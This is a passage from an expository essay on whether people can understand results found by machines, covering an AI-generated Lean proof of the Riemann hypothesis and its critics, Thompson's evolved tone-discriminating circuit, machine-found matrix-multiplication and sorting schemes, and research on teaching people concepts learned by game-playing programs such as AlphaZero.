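The proof rules out such a wave without controlling $G$ everywhere. It combines sums of this kind for several Dirichlet $L$-functions, using only positive weights so that their contributions from the same zero cannot cancel. It then shows that the combination stays below $x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$ for every $x$ between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $Y$ can be chosen arbitrarily large. An upper bound is enough because a wave that swings down also swings up, and the range from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$ is long enough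 to include an upward swing. Therefore, no zero can have a real part above ½. Since the zeros come in pairs, none can have a real part between 0 and ½ either.

The hard half is proving that upper limit. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of the method Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

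Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to tell whether one of its zeros is repeated, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves as one more repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the prime powers up to $X$. Sheshmani considers this a creative contribution by the AI.

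Mathematicians lack an account of why such a chain gives the upper limit. Two kernels have checked the easier half separately, with the upper limit as an assumption. For the hard half, the guide to the 14 components links each step to the code but had individually confirmed only some of its ingredients.

Specialists are familiar with theta lifts, and seem to be familiar with most of the other tools as well. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new type of mathematics. The proof is alien mainly because of how it combines known concepts and how many steps it has. That gives some reason to expect people will be able to understand it.

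The proof easily passes the verification test in section 2 but only partly passes the others. People can answer a few what-if questions. For example, if the upper limit failed, the easier half would still be valid but would prove nothing about the zeros. Sernau's version started from the original code, so it is not an independent rebuilding. The *extended* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a further family of functions that Alpöge's Lean theorems do not, would be a good test of whether someone knows where the method stops working. Alpöge expects the method to work there too. A person who understood the proof should be able to say whether it will, and what would have to change.

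### What the critics find missing

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". He also complained of nonsensical statements in Alpöge's note. Alpöge had himself warned that he was partly paraphrasing a summary by Claude that might make no sense. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard, whose criteria the proof had passed, making much the same point as Radziwiłł about the missing "why": "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

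The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already made this complaint in general terms in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Their paper *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a *logical* proof, which is a valid deduction that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an "answer" and reserve the word "solution" for one that is both logical and intelligible.

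They accept that intelligible arguments can also fall short, since a brilliant argument with gaps can stall a field. They cite Flyspeck as a case where mathematicians needed the logical half. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply the distinction to Alpöge's proof. They argue that a proof is special because a person can in principle check it without trusting anyone else.

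A Lean proof fits this description better than they allow. Anybody with a computer can check it without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, but doing so requires trusting the checker and teaches nothing about the primes. Their distinction between answers and solutions is still useful. Number theorists have published many results that assume the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions. An answer is enough to remove that assumption, but adapting the method to another problem requires a solution. Sheshmani makes the same distinction, but he also says that a correctly verified formal proof is a valid mathematical proof.

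The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is more hostile. It objects that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for the document, or even to understand it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. The objection about certainty was fair on 20 November, but the Lean community's checks made it out of date the next day. The objection about responsibility is harder to dismiss. The people who checked the proof can take responsibility for the theorem's statement and for the checking, but nobody can yet answer questions about the proof's argument. This does little harm with a theorem, but it would matter a great deal with a deployed system.

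Others expect understanding to come with time. Alpöge thinks much shorter arguments will follow and plans to write the proof up properly. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Deng Yu, a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, told Beijing Daily that a barely readable version might appear soon, and declined to judge the work until then. The optimists can point to how quickly the code shrank, but that may not lead to an explanation. Mathematicians are still looking for the reason the four-colour theorem is true.

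### Generation, verification and digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao divides the work on a theorem into three stages. People *generate* a proof, *verify* it, and then *digest* it by explaining it, refereeing and publishing it, and fitting it into the subject. Tao calls the last part of digestion canonicalization, when a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digestion. When people did every stage themselves, they usually had to do some of the digesting before they could find a proof.

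Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results by how digested they were. Alpöge and others announced all three on the same day, and each relied on AI and came with a Lean proof. The first shows that the speed of a fluid without friction can become infinite in a finite time, and its paper is readable. The second shows the same for a fluid with friction. Its paper is just about readable and uses a strategy that experts had expected to work, which is to calculate an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. It still needs a properly written proof. The Riemann proof ranks last because it existed only in Lean.

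In September, before any of these, Tao (2026) had worried that an AI could solve a problem in a way that made it less useful as a source of new ideas. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem. Engineers and weather forecasters already have good methods for calculating how fluids flow, and a proof would not change them much. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because working on it might lead to new ideas. If an AI-generated solution settles the question without providing such ideas, people have less reason to keep looking for them. It is too early to say whether this will happen to the Riemann hypothesis, but the effort mathematicians have put into reading the proof suggests that they have not lost interest.

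Digestion can be necessary even when a result is short. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The rule $(x, y) \mapsto (x - y^2,\, y)$ undoes this one. The *Jacobian determinant* of a rule measures how much it stretches or shrinks tiny regions around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial rule's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes it. A polynomial rule with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same point would refute this, because no rule can send that point back to both.

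In 2026, people using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. A student who knows some calculus can check it by computing the determinant and substituting the two points that the map sends to the same value. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. That suggests the example has some underlying structure. Checking the arithmetic does not reveal that structure, so the counterexample still needed to be explained after it was verified.

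The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has had to decide how well people must understand a proof before it awards the prize. It responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) reports that the institute called the news a moment of enormous historic significance but said that people must also gain a rigorous understanding of the proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules and that the proof must also win broad acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can wait, since paying the prize five years late would do no harm.

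## Circuits and algorithms found by machine search

Even a small mechanism can be hard to understand. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an automated search to design an electronic circuit with only 32 working parts, and three years later he still could not fully explain it. Machines have since found algorithms that looked just as strange at first, and people have explained some of them completely.

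### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, searched on a reconfigurable chip for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to put out a steady 5 volts for one signal and 0 volts for the other. Each cell on the chip performs a simple logical operation, such as putting out a 1 only if both inputs are 1. A string of 1,800 bits determines what each cell in a 10-by-10 corner does and which neighbours it takes its inputs from. The circuit had no clock to measure time with. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the slower signal takes a millisecond to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

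The search began with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed in ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored how much the average output differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, by recombining strings and flipping a few bits. The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the output was right for both tones and free of stray spikes.

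Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. He fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. He could fix 68 of the 100 cells at once. Some of the other 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of these, whose own output was not connected to anything, made it perform much worse. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

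The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon it ran on. When Thompson loaded the same string into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and restoring perfect performance took another 100 generations of search. Warming the chip with a light bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. Unlike a neural network's weights, which fully specify what the network computes, Thompson's 1,800 bits only partly specify what his circuit does, so someone who could read every bit would still lack part of the mechanism.

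In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a fuller analysis. They drew the circuit as a diagram of logic gates, as engineers normally would. According to the diagram, the circuit's signals should stop changing almost as soon as the input goes high and stay constant until it drops. Their measurements of power consumption and internal signals agreed. But within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly showed whether the input had been high for 0.05 or 0.5 milliseconds. The diagram can't explain this, because nothing in it changes while the input stays high and so nothing in it could have measured the duration.

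Some physical quantity in the chip must therefore change slowly while the logic does not change. Thompson and Layzell guessed that it was a stray electrical charge but could not confirm this. They ruled out several alternatives, including heat and pulses too short for their instruments to detect. The circuit did not work when they simulated it or built it from separate components, so they failed the rebuilding test.

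The logic diagram was accurate about everything it covered, and an engineer who tested its predictions would have confirmed them, but it left out the part that distinguishes the tones. An explanation in the terms people expect can pass many tests and still miss the mechanism, unless somebody also checks whether it accounts for the behaviour that made the system useful.

Thompson and Layzell did explain much of the rest. When the input drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and two other parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. The delays between these parts are critical. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of the delayed signals, which explains why they matter.

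This partial account helped address the worry that a fault might appear after weeks, which the search would have missed because it tested each circuit for only five seconds. Thompson and Layzell argued that such a fault was very unlikely, because all the logic returns to the same state every time the input goes high. However, their argument covers only the logic gates, and the unknown timing quantity lies outside them.

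### Strassen's seven products

With an algorithm, the physical details of the chip drop out, and people can check the whole mechanism on paper. Consider two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each a 2-by-2 grid of numbers. The top left entry of their product is $a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, and the other three entries also need two multiplications each, which makes eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

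$$\begin{aligned} m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\ m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\ m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\ m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) \end{aligned}$$

The four entries of the product are then

$$\begin{aligned} c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\ c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6 \end{aligned}$$

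Anyone can check this by expanding the brackets. For the top right entry, $m_3 + m_5$ is $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The middle terms cancel, leaving $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, which is the correct entry. The same method works for any scheme of this kind, regardless of how a machine found it. If every expanded expression matches the corresponding entry of the product, the scheme is correct for every choice of numbers.

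Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, we can cut each into quarters, apply the scheme to the quarters, and repeat until only single numbers remain. This takes ten rounds and $7^{10}$ multiplications, about 282 million, while the ordinary method takes over a billion. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the work grows roughly like $n^{2.81}$ instead of $n^3$.

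Strassen found his algorithm while trying to prove that seven products were not enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices, so a scheme can seem to have no explanation even when a person finds it. Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm*, remark that checking Strassen's scheme "gives no sense of why such a decomposition exists".

### Explaining the scheme with a triangle

Grochow and Moore's own explanation starts from an equilateral triangle. Three arrows of length 1, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, run from its centre to its corners. The arrows add up to zero, and combining measurements along all three gives every direction equal weight.

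The explanation also needs the *trace* of a matrix, written tr, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Let $X$ be a third matrix that contains only placeholders. The trace of $ABX$ contains every entry of the product $AB$, each multiplied by a different placeholder, so any formula for this trace is also a recipe for multiplying $A$ and $B$. In this notation, Grochow and Moore's formula is

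$$\mathrm{tr}(ABX) = \mathrm{tr}A\;\mathrm{tr}B\;\mathrm{tr}X + \frac{8}{27}\sum_{i,j,k}\,[w_i\cdot A(w_j-w_i)]\,[w_j\cdot B(w_k-w_j)]\,[w_k\cdot X(w_i-w_k)]$$

Each term takes one multiplication, of a number computed from $A$ by a number computed from $B$. The factor with $X$ only records where the result goes. The sum runs over all 27 ways of choosing three corners in order. If two of the chosen corners are the same, one of the differences is zero, so the whole term is zero. That leaves the six orderings of three different corners, which together with the term in front of the sum give seven multiplications.

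The formula follows from multiplying out the differences, which splits the sum into eight groups of terms. Because the arrows are evenly spread, one group gives $\mathrm{tr}(ABX)$ and another cancels the term in front. Each of the other six groups contains an arrow that appears only once, and that arrow sums to zero over the three corners, so the group vanishes.

A reader who has followed this can work out what would happen with other shapes. The four arrows from the centre of a square to its corners are also evenly spread and add up to zero, but they would leave 4 × 3 × 2 terms plus one, or 25, which is worse than the eight in the ordinary method. The reader can also see how far the idea extends. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the corresponding shape has $n+1$ corners and gives $n^3 - n + 1$ products. That is 25 for 3-by-3 matrices, but Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 in 1976.

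The triangle's scheme looks different from Strassen's, but mathematicians have known since 1978 that a change of coordinates turns any seven-product scheme into any other. Still, the explanation loses an advantage of Strassen's version, which obviously works in every number system because it uses only additions, subtractions and products. The triangle brings in fractions and $\sqrt3$.

People also disagree about which explanation is best. *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) gives a proof that needs only basic linear algebra and avoids writing out matrices. Grochow and Moore admire it but object that it still relies on a seemingly magical property of a multiplication table. What seems magical depends on the reader, but they have a good reason to prefer the triangle, since their argument extends to larger matrices.

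### What AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found

Strassen's scheme multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products, if we treat each matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a program from the AI company DeepMind, found a scheme with 47. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where terms that appear twice cancel because 1 + 1 = 0.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs the changed versions, and builds on the highest-scoring ones. It found a scheme with 48 products that works for ordinary numbers but uses complex numbers in its intermediate steps. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known scheme for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and beat it for 14.

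Mathematicians could verify the 48 products immediately, and they also worked to improve them. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers. They found it by studying the scheme's symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that only shuffle its 48 products. Two products, which they call seeds, generate the entire scheme. Applying 32 symmetries to one seed gives 32 products, and applying them to the other gives the remaining 16.

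This is a large step towards compression, since a reader needs only the two seeds and four basic symmetries from which the others follow. It is not yet an explanation like the triangle, because nobody has derived the two seeds from a simple idea, and Dumas and his colleagues write that the origin of such symmetries is unclear. Starting from symmetry also doesn't guarantee good schemes. In *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016), Grochow and Moore used symmetry to construct schemes by hand for matrices up to 5-by-5, but they set no records.

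The first version without complex numbers needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants besides its 48 products. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced these 315 operations to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*.

There are infinitely many schemes with 48 products that no change of coordinates can turn into one another. Explaining the particular numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme might therefore teach people little, whereas the triangle accounts for every scheme with seven products. Explaining why the whole family exists would be more useful.

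Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, checked all 4,096 coefficients for one such family at once. Agarwal then showed that any scheme with fewer products must replace at least 13 of the 48 in one member of the family, counting a product as replaced if it contributes differently to the answer. Small repairs therefore cannot shorten that scheme. This is a good answer to a what-if question about a mechanism nobody has fully explained.

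Knowing that a scheme exists doesn't make it easy to find again. In *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026), 400 attempts to train a network to find a scheme with 48 products all failed. It is also unclear whether 48 is the minimum:

| Matrices | Ordinary method | Fewest products known | Proved lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3-by-3 | 27 | 23 | 19 (23 modulo 2) |
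| 4-by-4 | 64 | 48 (47 modulo 2) | 34 |

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that Laderman's scheme, published 50 years earlier, is the best possible for multiplying 3-by-3 matrices modulo 2.

### The limit for very large matrices

For very large matrices, the important number is the *exponent*, which describes how fast the work grows with $n$. Applying a 48-product scheme repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.79. Theorists had already lowered the best known exponent to just above 2.37 by other methods, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve helped to lower it a little further. The program searched with approximate arithmetic, and a separate step confirmed the result with exact fractions, so people could verify the result without trusting the search.

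This record was beaten two months later. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, found by an unnamed internal model. Rafael Pass published an independent version. Digestion, in Tao's sense, began within weeks. By 27 October, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) had explained the method for specialists and given an explicit algorithm.

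In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. If the proof holds, it refutes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a 111-page paper whose proof is partly machine-checked. Outside researchers have not yet reviewed the result, according to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026). According to the theorem, multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices this gives only 12, well below the 34 that mathematicians had already proved necessary. Even an exponent of exactly 9/4 would not explain the 48-product scheme.

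### AlphaDev's missing instruction

A much smaller discovery has a complete explanation. In 2023 DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a program that searched for shorter sorting routines written in a processor's basic instructions. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best that people had written, because it omits an instruction that copies a value from one place to another.

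Suppose three places hold the numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$, and an earlier comparison has already put the last two in order, so $B \le C$. The usual routine continues as follows:

1. Put the larger of $A$ and $C$ in the third place, and keep the smaller as a temporary value $t$.
2. Copy $t$ into the first place.
3. Compare $t$ with $B$. If $t$ is smaller, leave the first two places alone. Otherwise put $B$ in the first place and $t$ in the second.

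AlphaDev's routine skips step 2. This looks like a mistake, because the first place still holds $A$, and $t$ might be $C$.

If the routine starts with 5, 9 and 2, the earlier comparison swaps the last two, giving 5, 2, 9. The larger of 5 and 9 goes in the third place, and $t$ is 5. Since 5 is not smaller than 2, the routine puts 2 in the first place and 5 in the second, giving 2, 5, 9. Copying $t$ into the first place would have been pointless, because 2 would have overwritten it straight away. If the routine starts with 1, 9 and 2 instead, $t$ is 1. Since 1 is smaller than 2, the first place keeps the 1 it already holds.

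The copy would matter only if $t$ were $C$ and smaller than $B$. The earlier comparison ensures that $C$ is never smaller than $B$, so whenever $t$ is smaller than $B$, it must be $A$, which is already in the first place.

This explanation also shows when the shortcut fails. Without the earlier comparison, 5, 9 and 2 would stay in that order. Then $t$ would be 2, the third place would receive 5, and the first two places would not change, so the result would be 5, 9, 5 and the 2 would be lost. A programmer who understands this can predict what the routine will do, rewrite it from memory, and use the same trick wherever an earlier step has fixed an order. The routine is also easy to verify, because three different numbers have only six possible orders.

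### An algorithm explained before publication

AlphaDev's shortcut is small enough for anyone who knows some programming to explain. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an AI-generated solution to the much harder problem of finding a *minimum spanning tree* in linear time.

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. If the links between three towns cost 3, 4 and 5, the company should build the first two. An algorithm has to look at every link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links, $m$. Theorists wanted to know whether an algorithm that only compares costs, and makes no random choices, could always finish in time proportional to $m$.

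By 1995 they had an algorithm that does so on average, using random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published one that makes no random choices and misses the target by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below 5 for any input that could exist in practice. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. Their algorithm uses an exhaustive search to find the best procedure for very small networks, then uses that procedure in solving large ones. They could prove that these procedures were optimal without reading them.

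The 2026 result implies that Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm also runs in linear time. Computer scientists had therefore had a linear-time algorithm since 2002. They understood how it worked and could prove that it was optimal, but could not determine whether it ran in linear time.

Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as saying that the main ideas of their spanning tree paper were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three specialists verified, simplified and clarified the algorithm before they posted it, so they can answer questions about it and take responsibility for it. Alpöge, by contrast, released the Riemann proof before anyone could follow it. Khanna, Putterman and Song may not know how Astra came up with the ideas, but a person can use, correct or improve the algorithm without knowing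 that.

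## Chess knowledge passed from machines to people

Khanna, Putterman and Song turned an AI's ideas into an explanation for other specialists, but it would be hard to measure how much their readers learn from it. Learning is easier to measure in chess, because players can look for the best move in a set of positions before and after a lesson, and a superhuman chess program can mark their answers.

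### A table of perfect moves

Computers have worked out perfect play for endings with only a few pieces left. An *endgame table* lists every arrangement of those pieces and gives the result with best play on both sides and the number of moves it takes. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program repeats these two rules until they mark nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

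In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the endgame table for a king and two bishops against a king and a knight. For more than a century, chess books had taught that the defender could draw by setting up a particular fortress. The table showed that the bishops can break the fortress and win from nearly every position, though this can take up to 66 moves.

John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, then tried to master this ending from the table. He could look up the best move in any position, but even after long study he could not play the ending reliably. He could see which square a bishop belonged on, but he had to guess why.

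Roycroft had complete access to a table that was never wrong, but one man's difficulty with one ending does not prove that tables are bad teachers. The ending may have no short description, in which case no teacher could have helped him much. Researchers tried to shorten such tables automatically. As Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, early learning programs condensed chess endings into decision trees, which classify a position through a series of questions. The trees were so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding them. A later program limited each of its definitions to about seven clauses, because psychologists had estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory.

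### The human window

The AI pioneer Donald Michie thought that people could learn from a machine only if its knowledge came in a suitable form. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes his idea of a *human window*, which covers programs whose balance of storage and calculation suits human understanding. An endgame table lies outside the window because it takes an enormous amount of memory, though hardly any calculation. A program that has only the rules and searches millions of positions before each move lies outside it because it relies too heavily on calculation. People remember a modest number of patterns and calculate a few moves ahead. For example, a beginner who wants to checkmate with a king and a rook learns to shut the enemy king into a box and make the box smaller, which takes one sentence to remember and a little calculation at each move.

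Danny Kopec and Michie applied this to safety in a 1983 report for the European Commission. They warned of a mismatch between how machines represent a task and the concepts of the people in charge of it. In a nuclear power station or an air traffic control centre, operators who cannot follow what an automated system is doing may not know when to overrule it. Kopec and Michie wanted designers to build such systems around concepts the operators could use.

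That remedy suits systems that people design. A learned mechanism has whatever form training gives it, so somebody has to translate it afterwards and test whether the translation works.

### Measuring whether a machine can teach

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the *weak* criterion if its performance improves with more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. The *ultra-strong* criterion requires the program to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

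Stephen Muggleton and colleagues made the third criterion measurable in 2018. As the *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) explains, they defined a rule's *comprehensibility* to a group of people as the average accuracy with which the group classifies new cases after briefly studying the rule and putting it away. People put the rule away so that they can't look up the answers.

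Muggleton's team used programs that learn logical rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y". In one set of trials, people found rules harder to apply when the rules were complex or relied on helper concepts with meaningless names. In another, people could not reliably work out a relation from examples alone, but could apply the program's definition of it to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result shows that a concept can be hard for people to discover but easy for them to use once a machine has found it.

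Ai and colleagues then asked whether a machine's explanation could also do harm. They defined its effect as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

where each $C$ is the average accuracy on new cases, with the explanation and with examples alone. An explanation is harmful if $E$ is negative.

They first tried noughts and crosses with three groups of people and found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

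A program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules rely on *pairs*. A player has a pair when two of their marks are in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent then cannot win immediately and can block only one pair. To win in three, a player makes a single pair that forces the opponent to block in a place that still leaves a two-pair move available.

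Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and selected 58 whose scores on a first test were close to average. They randomly split the 58 into two equal groups. Everybody answered 15 questions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then answered rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. One group also saw explanations, based on MIPlain's rules, of why the right moves worked and the wrong ones did not.

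For wins in two moves, the group given explanations did better than the group without them ($p = 0.028$, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 per cent of the time). For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in three, the two groups started level, but the scores of the group given explanations then fell ($p = 0.005$). Because the experiment compared three kinds of question, a single result at 0.028 could fairly easily be luck, so the evidence that explanations can do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help.

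Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a *cognitive window*, a version of Michie's idea with two limits. An explanation does harm when it is too long to learn, because people remember part of it and apply that part wrongly. It brings no benefit when following it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, as with a win in one move. The full rule for three moves has seven clauses. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written accounts of their strategies that the online group could manage programs of about two clauses, and a small group of students about four.

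People also could rarely describe in writing what they were doing. Online participants who had seen the explanations wrote 37 accounts of two-move wins, and only two met the researchers' standard for a good account. If understanding includes being able to explain something in one's own words, as Hills requires, then scoring correct moves tests only part of it.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* continued this work and found that the order in which people learn concepts can affect how well they understand them. It might therefore be possible to teach the three-move rule in stages. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reported that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing what to test next.

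### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the most promising lines of play.

Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers can read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Some of the rest may be less familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien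 representations. However, accuracy could also drop because the network has finished using a human concept, so the drop alone does not show that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked directly for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. The direction is a list of numbers $v$ with one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each entry by the matching activation and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

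To find such a direction, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior line it had also examined. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, the direction has to satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

with as few nonzero entries as possible. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (2, 5, 3) and then (3, 4, 1) along the better line, and (2, 3, 3) and then (1, 2, 4) along the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) works, since 5 is more than 3 and 4 is more than 2. Neither the first activation nor the third would do alone, because each starts out equal in the two lines. For plans whose purpose is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

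A direction found from one position may not be meaningful in others, and even a useful one may already be familiar to chess players. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, the later one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They searched two late layers whose activations varied in more independent ways over AlphaZero's games than over grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, there were 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

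They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of those positions and tested it on others. Fifty passes through a small training set brought it to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

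A second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 per cent of all candidates survived both filters.

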